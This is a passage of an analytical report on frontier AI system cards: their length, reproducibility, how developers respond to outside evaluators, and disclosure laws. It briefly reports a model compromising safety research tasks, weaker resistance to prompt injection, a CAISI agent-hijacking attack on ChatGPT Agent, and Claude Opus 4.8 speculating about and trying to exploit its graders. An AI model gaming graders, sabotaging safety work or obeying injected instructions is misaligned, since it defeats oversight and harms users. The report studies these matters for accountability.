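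They made that estimate by comparing the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Those scores often came from two different people, one for each proposal, which adds noise. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, so 77% may be a little low.

Fable 5's 60% could be partly luck. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the best of 19 independent guessers would typically score about 60%. But Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer. It improved by the same 12 points in a harder format where it saw one proposal at a time, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce both gains.

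Some of the gap between Fable 5 and the experts comes from not following the rubric. Each proposal was an answer to a question, and the rubric's instruction was not to focus on how well it answered. The models saw the same rubric as the researchers but often focused on this anyway. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, much closer to the experts. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. A better prompt might therefore close part of the gap, but it would not obviously stop models from changing their stated preference, by up to 25 percentage points, when they saw the same two proposals in the opposite order.

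A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before discussion, so the objection is a fair criticism of both scores.

Newer models did not do better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after Fable 5 and were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE. TASTE has only 92 pairs, so small differences between models mean little. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals with soundness ratings from conference reviewers. A test of that size would have less than a third of TASTE's margin of error.

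METR tested models on designing new AI evaluations, a task closer to outside reviewers' own work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) draws on these tests, in which METR researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's reporting. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff may be hard to please because they design evaluations for a living, but they would also have to use the results.

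AI does much better when it can see how its ideas turn out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI agent ran them and reported the results, and the model could then change its plan. The baseline was the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts across all eight. Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline. It used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

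The two kinds of result are compatible. In TasteVal, a model that designs a poor experiment gets feedback and can try another. Someone reading a system card gets only the results the developer chose and can't run another experiment to settle a doubt. AI may therefore help testers, who can run the model again, sooner than it helps readers.

How much time AI saves reviewers depends on how much of their work is searching and comparing. If a reviewer spends two hours reading a card and eight hours evaluating its claims, a perfect AI reading assistant would save at most two of those ten hours. Access to the developers' best models would not raise that limit unless those models could also do some of the evaluation.

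## Whether long documents inform or obscure

People who praise long system cards and people who complain about them often judge them by different standards. A safety result is disclosed if the developer prints it anywhere in the document, findable if a reader with limited time is likely to come across it, and verifiable if someone outside the company can check it. Extra pages usually help with disclosure, but they can make everything else in the document harder to find, and they help with verification only if they contain what an outsider needs to check the results.

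If a developer's 60-page card contains ten facts that outside reviewers ought to know, and its next card contains fifteen in 240 pages, disclosure has risen by half. But a reader with time for 60 pages would find all ten facts in the first card and, choosing pages at random, only about four in the second. Real readers do better because they start with the summary, follow the contents list and search for particular words. These habits help most with facts they already expect, because they have to know which words to search for.

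Whether a passage gets noticed also depends on how many people are looking. Willison described the passage in Claude Fable 5's card about limiting the model's help with AI development as "tucked away". According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a web copy of the card, the passage was in Section 1.5, near the front of the 319 pages. A commenter on the forum Hacker News quoted it 52 minutes after somebody posted the card there. One reader working alone could easily have missed it, and a less famous model might not attract as many readers.

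### Bad news beneath a good headline

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, analysed the same card in the summer of 2026. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the results. Michael Riegler and colleagues compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

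CAISS found three ways in which Mythos 5's safety had got worse. In UK AISI's tests, which Anthropic reported in the card, the model was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. The model also handled conversations about self-harm less well. Anthropic disclosed all this, but CAISS objected that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. CAISS found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regards the problem as industry-wide.

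A short summary of a long card can leave out important context, just as the card's own headline can. Simula's summary reports a sevenfold rise without giving the underlying rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%, so readers have to go back to the test results to know how worried to be.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review of the May card, found a similar pattern. It praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but argues that in places its reassurance goes further than its evidence. In one test, an attacker had 200 attempts to hijack the model while it operated a computer. With safeguards on, the attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7 and 21.4% for Mythos Preview. Someone who read only Anthropic's general conclusion, that safeguards closed the gap in robustness, would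 have been misled about computer use.

A long card can still put bad news where readers will find it quickly. On the second page of the 212-page card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it now assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

The best-known complaint about length concerns the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Six days after the launch, the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer objected in a flyingpenguin blog post, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, that only seven of the card's 244 pages dealt with the claim that the model was too dangerous to release.

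The count is right for the section headed "Cyber", which runs from page 47 to page 53. But Anthropic also explained the decision on pages 10, 13 and 14, and on page 47 it referred readers to a separate blog post for the details. That makes ten pages, or about 4% of a card whose contents list goes up to page 245. The pages are easy to find because the contents list has entries for both "Release decision process" and "Cyber", so the small share is weak evidence of whether readers could find the argument.

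Ottenheimer's stronger complaint is about what those pages lack. Anthropic said in its launch announcements that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Despite the card's length, its cyber section contains no such total, no list of the flaws and no breakdown by severity, which is evidence a security specialist would want.

Yet the post's best evidence comes from the card. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defences removed, and let it try to turn them into working attacks. It fully succeeded in 72.4% of 250 runs. Nearly all those successes relied on the same two bugs, and when Anthropic took them out, the rate fell to 4.4%. The two results are one page apart, and a shorter card could easily have included only the first.

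Ottenheimer, a hostile reader, found the right number in a long system card but wrongly concluded from it that Mythos Preview was barely distinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that its supposed danger was marketing. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs, whereas Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. Five months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built a working attack on the official release of a widely used browser.

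### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

CAISS also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 card. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods. Others needed a very large computing budget, or settings that customers can't select. Simula adds that OpenAI and Google have similar practices, and that Anthropic gave more information than either about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'. Contamination occurs when a model has seen test questions during training and so scores higher than it should.

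The comparison with Anthropic's past disclosures was less favourable because the company had stopped giving some details about contamination. CAISS also criticised the hidden limit on AI development work. The researchers concluded that the card overstated how far outsiders could verify it and understated how serious the safety regressions were.

People who tried to test the models themselves also had trouble. Fable 5's safeguards sometimes refused a request or passed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its index. A tester could count those tasks as failures or accept the older model's answers, but the resulting scores would measure different things. Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public, so testers without private access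 could not run it.

Sometimes the missing information would have fit on one line. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for families of models. Developers who use OpenAI's service can choose dated versions, such as the one from 7 August 2025. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that an auditor can't tell from the card which dated version produced the scores.

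*Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 213 published results for GPT-5 on 118 benchmarks. For 202 of them (95%), the organisation that reported the result left out at least one of two basic settings: how randomly the model chose its words and how long its answers could be. The results came from 19 organisations, so outside testers share the blame with OpenAI. On one mathematics test, three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Missing settings may not explain the whole spread, but readers can't work out what does without knowing the settings.

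None of these gaps would take many pages to fill. In August, Simula's *State of AI in Norway* reported CAISS's broader conclusion that nobody should treat a company's system card as independent safety assurance. The report added that organisations planning to use a model for high-risk work need independent tests in their own setting.

### Whether longer reports score better

The closest thing to a direct test comes from chemical and biological risk. STREAM is a 2025 checklist of what a developer should report about its tests for these risks, such as the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the grading method and the scores of human experts. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to three reports from that spring. Usually two of the three researchers judged each test separately, then all three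 settled disagreements and invited the developers to comment.

The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each developer at least partly met on a single test, next to the page counts given earlier.

| Report | Pages | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, laboratory protocols test | 31.5 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| OpenAI o3, long-form biorisk test | 31.5 | 8 of 22 | 36% |
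| Claude Opus 4, best test | 122 | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best test | 17 | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The shortest report scored worst, but the longest did not score best. OpenAI's protocols test scored higher than any test in Anthropic's card, which is nearly four times as long as OpenAI's. Two tests within OpenAI's report also differed more in score than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best results did. Three reports can't establish a trend, and the 17-page count for Google comes from its spring card, whereas Reed and colleagues read a version dated 27 June. Still, the scores suggest that readers can't judge the quality of reporting by page count.

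For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three developers gave at least some of the information. No developer met the other seven. None printed a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated what result would have changed its conclusion. All three could have improved by copying one another, but they would still have omitted some of what a specialist most needs.

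A broader measure shows a similar pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, computing power, safety tests and usage. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, Anthropic's score fell by 5 points, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29. Over roughly the same period, the assessment in Anthropic's card grew from six pages to more than a hundred.

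The criteria and the set of companies both changed, so that drop alone doesn't show that companies became less open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original indicators. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), adds that the team made several of them stricter. But some of the decline was real. Wan and colleagues found cases in which a company had stopped disclosing something it once disclosed.

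Comparing companies within 2025 avoids the problem of changing criteria. Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did, along with others that OpenAI did not, and its card was much longer. Google, however, ranked above OpenAI with a shorter card. Meta had the shortest card of the four and ranked lowest. The index also draws on sources other than cards. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own transparency reports for it, while the researchers compiled Anthropic's. Companies that wrote their own tended to score considerably higher, so Anthropic may have lost points by not taking part.

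The two comparisons show that very short documents do badly, and that beyond a few dozen pages the choice of what to report matters more than the amount. For example, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audits Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The most notable disclosure it identifies is a single measure, in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, of how much reading a model's chain of thought helps a monitor. No developer had reported that before in a standard release.

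### What investors miss in long filings

Researchers have much better data on company annual reports. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014), studied more than 60,000 reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2011. They reasoned that if investors understand a report, they should settle on a value for the company more easily, so its share price should move less in the following weeks. They found that prices were more volatile after reports with larger file sizes, which were also associated with bigger earnings surprises and more disagreement among analysts.

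File size predicted these outcomes better than the Fog Index, a standard readability formula based on sentence length and the share of words with three or more syllables. The formula counts "company" and "management" as difficult words, though investors know them well. But a complicated business needs a longer report and is also harder to value, however well its managers write. Loughran and McDonald adjusted for company size and other differences, but that can't fully remove the effect of complexity.

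In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen tested whether investors notice changes in company filings. They compared American companies' quarterly and annual filings from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' filings a year earlier. Buying shares in the companies that had changed their text least and betting against those that had changed it most would have earned up to 1.88 percentage points a month, or more than 22% a year, after adjustment for common sources of risk. Changes to the risk section produced the largest gains.

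Share prices hardly reacted when the filings came out. They moved over the following months, as investors learned from other sources the bad news implied by the new wording. Anyone could have found the information on the first day by comparing two public documents.

Readers of system cards take similar shortcuts. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz said he would gloss over whatever had not changed much, because he had just gone through very similar documents for three earlier models. This is a sensible way to save time, provided the reader can tell what has changed.

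Developers often don't tell readers what they have changed in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they set danger thresholds. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks and checked whether each developer's own account of the revision mentioned each important change. For 64% of the changes, the account omitted what had changed, the direction of the change, or both. For 30%, it didn't mention even the general kind of commitment involved. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the first measure, developers failed to disclose 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

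Zhu used a Claude model for the first round of coding and reviewed about a third of the rows individually. No second person coded the data independently, so the exact rates are uncertain. Developers that listed more separate changes left fewer unannounced, which supports the defenders of detail. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every revision of its framework since version 2.2. Zhu checked one of these copies in full, and it showed all five important changes. Without it, readers would have missed two of them.

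The comparison with annual reports is imperfect. Share prices give a daily measure of what investors believe, and investors who notice something early can profit from it. Nobody earns a comparable reward for spotting a regression in a system card. Annual reports also follow a legal format that changes little from year to year, so new wording stands out. Developers rewrite large parts of a system card for each model and replace old tests with new ones. But there are thousands of listed companies and only a few dozen frontier models a year, and the most important cards get far more attention than a typical filing. The finance studies are good evidence that people overlook public information in long documents, but they can't show how often that happens with system cards.

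### What a shorter card would leave out

Defenders of long cards can accept all this and still object to shortening them. Readers may eventually find a fact that is buried in a long card, but they can't find one the developer has removed. The developer also decides what to remove, knowing which results look bad.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models but omitted the scores of human experts. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. The missing scores would have fitted into one row of a table, and they change how a reader sees the risk. OpenAI's short overview of GPT-6 Astra similarly reported a fall in misbehaviour but omitted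 the accompanying rise in evaluation awareness.

Detail can also let a specialist correct a developer's mistaken conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which looked like no progress. OpenAI also said it had used a version in which the model picks one answer from a list. When SecureBio, which had designed the test, ran a harder version that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version probably could no longer distinguish between the models. If OpenAI had reported only "no increase in virology ability", a specialist would have had no reason to look further.

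The Opus 4.8 review depends on the same kind of detail. Anthropic and other developers increasingly look for signs that a model is thinking about how someone will grade it. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about how to satisfy a grader in ways the task didn't intend. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found some awareness of being graded in around 5% of sampled episodes, and signs of trying to exploit the grader in about 0.5%. The reviewer used these figures to argue that reading the chain of thought misses much of what matters. Anthropic warned that the 0.5% was sensitive to its method and included harmless cases. The disagreement is unresolved, but outsiders can debate it only because Anthropic published the figures.

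AI tools strengthen the case for keeping the detail, since software can search a 300-page card in seconds but can't recover a result the developer left out. Wan and colleagues found AI agents useful for gathering information for their index, although they still checked every item by hand.

However, a long document can reassure people who haven't understood it. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) read eight release documents from four developers and warns that "Length can create its own opacity." He thinks Meta's report on Muse Spark, the most expansive of the eight, could make readers confident before they had grasped the limits of its tests. He proposes letting an outsider follow each step from a test result to a danger threshold, then to the safeguard, and then to the remaining risk. A long card or several linked documents can meet that standard, but a short card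 can do so only if it keeps the steps that a summary usually drops.

### A test with planted facts

A fairly cheap experiment could test whether length does more to inform readers or to obscure important facts. Researchers would write a realistic system card of about 200 pages for an invented model, so that nobody could look up the answers. They would plant a dozen important facts in it, made up of regressions, surprises such as a hidden safeguard, and contradictions between distant pages. They would then produce a 20-page version, give each reader one of the two versions and two hours, and ask them to list everything a regulator should know.

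A planted fact that the short card omits has to count as a miss, or the comparison would unfairly favor the short card. Let *k* be the share of planted facts that the short card keeps, *s* the chance that a reader finds one of those facts in it, and *l* the chance that a reader finds a planted fact in the long card. The short card serves a single reader better if *k* × *s* is greater than *l*. If readers find 80% of the planted facts in the short card and 30% of those in the long one, the short card is better as long as it keeps more than 37.5% of them.

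The answer can change with more readers. The table shows the share of all planted facts that at least one reader would find if the short card keeps half of them and everyone works independently.

| Independent readers | Long card | Short card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 51% | 48% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% |

A single reader learns more from the short card, but two readers together learn slightly more from the long one. The short card contains only half of what there is to find, so adding readers can't get them past that half. With these invented numbers, both sides would be right about different readers. A journalist working alone on release day would do better with a short card, and a group of specialists would do better with a long one.

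The experiment could measure *k*, *s* and *l* directly. To distinguish a difference between 30% and 40% from chance, each group would need about 350 searches for a fact, or some 30 readers looking for a dozen facts each, and more if some readers are much better than others. Two people should write separate short versions, one as a neutral editor and the other as an employee hoping for a smooth launch. Comparing what they keep would show how much of the danger in a short card comes from its length and how much from the incentives of whoever shortens it.

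Half the readers should also have an AI assistant. If those readers find nearly as much in the long card as in the short one, its length barely hinders them. If they still miss the surprises and contradictions, better search tools won't be enough to make long cards readable.

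## Whether companies act on what outside reviewers find

Fast releases shorten the time available to act on an outside finding. Suppose a tester reports a serious fault ten days after a launch, and the developer's next flagship model comes out 19 days later. If nobody is required to respond to the report, the developer can spend those 19 days finishing the new model. The report then describes an old model, and the tester has to repeat the test on the new one to learn whether it has the same fault. Torchbearer Community, a newsletter that covers AI risk, argues that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone is required to act on them.

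Testers are in a weak position to demand that developers respond to their findings, because most depend on developers' goodwill for access. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some also depend on developers for money.

### 179 findings and 25 recorded responses

Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to measure how often companies respond to outside reviewers' findings. The Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center published their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, on 18 November 2026. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

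Most of those findings did not call for a trackable response. The team kept 211 that were adverse, rested on empirical tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might involve a credible safety hazard. It judged the hazard by the developers' own published safety frameworks, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as outside the risks it had committed to address. Of the 211, 179 also met the team's preset criteria for significant risk.

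The team found no specific and proportionate response on the public record for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if it was a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly documented it and explicitly said which finding prompted it.

Governments did little more than companies. The team documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

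### What a missing record means

The 86% can include warnings that companies acted on or rebutted. If a developer retrains its next model on the attacks described in an academic's report but never mentions the academic, the study counts that as no response. It also counts a careful published rebuttal as no response, since a rebuttal is not a mitigation. Some rebuttals will be right. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots, and a test built that way can misjudge a model that works with tools.

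Companies also have reasons to fix faults quietly. OpenAI treats reports of security vulnerabilities as confidential and asks the people who send them not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, but promises updates only when it has something noteworthy to share. Such confidentiality is normal in computer security, where early publicity helps attackers. But a fault that a company fixes this way may never appear in a published evaluation, or may appear there with no public sign that it was fixed.

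The recorded response rate of 14% counts only the actions that companies documented and credited, so the actual rate could be higher. If companies documented and credited half of their fixes, they acted on 28% of the findings. If they did so for one in five, they acted on 70%. To have acted on all 179 findings, they would have had to leave about six fixes unrecorded for every one they recorded.

A ratio of six to one seems too high, because a fix is good publicity and developers already publish hundreds of pages of evidence that they are careful. The true rate is probably well above 14% and well below 100%, and the study can't narrow that range much. The Belfer Center team therefore concludes only that, based on the information available, there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

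Research on other companies has the same weakness. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies disclose and manage AI risks, relied on public documents and acknowledges that it probably underestimates what the companies do. Its researchers invited corrections from the 178 companies for which they had contact details. They suggest using surveys, interviews and incident reports to find practices that companies don't publish.

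For frontier models, researchers could also take the 154 findings without a recorded response and repeat each original test on the same company's current public model, which needs no cooperation from the developer. If a fault no longer appears, something has changed, though not necessarily because of the review, and the newer model might simply recognise the test. But a fault that is still there after several releases would be much stronger evidence of neglect than a system card that doesn't mention the finding.

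The strict definition is easier to defend if the aim is to judge accountability, because customers, regulators and rival testers can't rely on a fix that nobody has announced. OpenAI's fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak may have been excellent, but UK AISI could not properly test it, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that it worked.

The 86% covers the whole period from 2023 to 2026, so it can't show whether companies became less responsive as releases sped up. A comparison by year would have to allow the same response time for every finding, say 90 days, because a finding from August 2026 had at most three and a half months before the study came out, while one from the spring of 2023 had more than three years. Faster releases could also lower the recorded rate even if companies acted on findings as often as before, because a developer that ships a new model every month can include a fix in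 the next model instead of issuing a separate one that someone might credit to the finding.

### Fixes that took days

Developers have sometimes acted quickly on outside findings. OpenAI describes how the US institute CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. It used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. The attack got past several of the product's protections and succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

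More recently, SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals to help users evade DNA-order screening. According to the published dates, OpenAI supplied updated versions about three days after SecureBio sent its first findings, and it fixed the weakness before the public could use the model.

Both faults were narrow, and the tester could show the developer exactly what went wrong and rerun the same test afterwards. Many findings are harder to act on. When Apollo reports that a model often recognises when it is being tested, the developer has no patch to install. It could still restrict access or delay the launch, and the study would count either as a response, but both would burden the developer far more than a day of engineering work. A developer could therefore fix nearly every fault that is easy to fix and still not respond to the most worrying findings.

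A US export-control order forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred the company from distributing the models to people outside the United States and to foreign nationals inside it, including the company's own employees. Anthropic said the order was so broad that it had to switch the models off for everyone. According to Fortune (2026), officials had told the company that outside research on a jailbreak prompted the order. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial model, and a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research said it wasn't geared toward offensive use.

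The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of such controls to AI models unprecedented. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. That was 18 days after the order, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 soon afterwards. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

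This may be the one binding action that the Belfer Center team counted. It shows that a government can get a developer's full attention within hours, but it was an obviously flawed way to handle outside findings. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. When officials lifted it, Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had satisfied them, as reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. So other testers couldn't tell what standard Anthropic had failed or how it later met that standard, and other developers couldn't tell what might get their own models withdrawn.

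### Duties to answer in other industries

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms like those in these sectors, covering reviewer access, company responses, remedies, verification of those remedies, and follow-up. American rules in the five sectors offer examples of such duties.

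| Sector | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|
| Food | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall if a food is likely to cause serious harm and the company won't recall it voluntarily. |
| Drugs | An FDA warning letter asks for a written reply within 15 working days that sets out the corrections. The FDA can inspect again before it closes the case. |
| Nuclear energy | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make a plant's operator state in writing what it has corrected, what it still has to correct and when it will comply. |
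| Transport | The Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any. |
| Finance | The board that oversees auditors publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. |

The transport rule is the most instructive for AI. The Safety Board investigates crashes but can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline, so it has about as much formal power as METR or Apollo. But the government department that has those powers must reply to it in writing. The department can refuse to act, but its refusal goes on the public record. If developers had a similar duty, the public would know which findings in the 86% they had fixed, disputed or declined to act on, instead of having to guess from their silence.

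The deadlines would need to be much shorter. At Anthropic's average of one flagship every 29 days, a developer would launch three more models before a 90-day reply was due, and about a dozen before the auditors' 12-month deadline. A deadline tied to the next release would suit AI better. Before launching a successor, the developer would have to answer every significant finding about its current model and say whether the successor has the same fault. The two OpenAI fixes suggest that this is practical for narrow faults. For harder faults, the developer might have to say that it knows of no remedy, which customers and governments would also want to know.

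*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 90% for its commitment to share results with the public, the government and its own board, but only 50% on replication, because the framework did not require outsiders to repeat the results. Anthropic also promised to "solicit input from external experts", which does not commit it to acting on that input. Verification is also weak in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk, so a tester who helped to fix one version may not get to examine later ones.

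New laws fill part of the gap. Illinois' SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, including its requirements on the company's published safety framework. This is different from following up on a weakness that UK AISI has found in a particular model. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and demand mitigation or withdrawal if it finds a serious systemic risk. But a report from Apollo or a university doesn't by itself oblige the developer to act.

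A proposed American framework shows how a duty can fail when the agency responsible has too few staff. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but it could not block a launch, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that this requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep pace with every frontier release. It also warns about vague triggers. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody had settled which incidents were serious enough to report. A duty to answer "significant" findings would have the same problem unless someone defined the term beforehand, as the Belfer Center team did for its own count.

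Confidentiality need not be a major obstacle to making companies act on reviewers' findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving a reviewer's full findings, including the confidential parts, to both the company and an oversight body. The public would get a shorter statement of the evaluation's limits and overall result. The oversight body could then require the company to fix the problems without publishing details that attackers could use.

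Checking the repairs would add to reviewers' work, though perhaps not by much. The study's 179 significant findings came from 42 months, or about four a month across the industry, and that rate has probably risen since 2023. In the first half of 2026, the seven major developers together released about four flagships a month. At those rates, follow-up would mean roughly one extra retest for each flagship, using an existing test.

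## Proposals to change when safety information is disclosed

A developer that learns of a fault before launch can fix it or delay the release, but fixing one reported after launch means changing a product that people already use. Much of the debate about reform therefore concerns staggered disclosure, the sharing of safety information at several set times instead of all at once on release day. Some proposals would give testers the model or the public its documents earlier. Others would change who gets the model first or when companies launch.

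### What current rules require

| Rule | What has to happen, and when | Does it bind developers? | Time for outsiders before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office gets a Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later if it has an interim report | Signing is voluntary, but the law behind it binds | "Adequate" time for testers, such as 20 business days; none for readers |
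| AEF-1 standard | Testers of very new systems often need at least 20 business days | No | For testers, if the developer agrees |
| California's SB 53 | The developer publishes a transparency report before or at deployment | Yes | None guaranteed |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | None guaranteed |
| US framework of June 2026 | The government gets access up to 30 days before release | Not on paper | For the government only, with no minimum |

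The two state laws clearly bind developers but do not guarantee outsiders any time for testing. The documents that mention a month of testing let developers avoid it.

Developers that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. This is an example rather than a fixed minimum, so a developer could argue that a familiar test needs less. Georgetown University's CSET describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, so a developer that doesn't sign has to meet its duties under the Act some other way. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview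 of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office must receive the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The public gets only a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. The Code sets no date for publishing it.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* reports that California requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish its report "either before or concurrently with" deployment. A developer can therefore comply by releasing the model and the report at the same time. The law still does some good, because it could penalize a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which launched weeks before its model card. But a California Legislature analysis of the bill shows that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is small next to the revenue from a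 frontier model.

New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026). The text quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets the same "before, or concurrently with" deadline and also covers substantially modified versions of existing models. Legislators wrote in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that developers should take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The deadline departs from that principle because it is the same for a modest update as for a model that crosses a new danger threshold.

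The federal framework comes from an executive order of June 2026. It sets 30 days as the maximum period of government access, so a developer that gives two days is also within the limit. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that developers now face licensing in practice. It cites the June export-control order against Anthropic and OpenAI's decision, at the government's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Outsiders can't easily judge how the framework works. According to The Information (2026), the administration was refusing in early November to release information about it.

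### Earlier access for testers and governments

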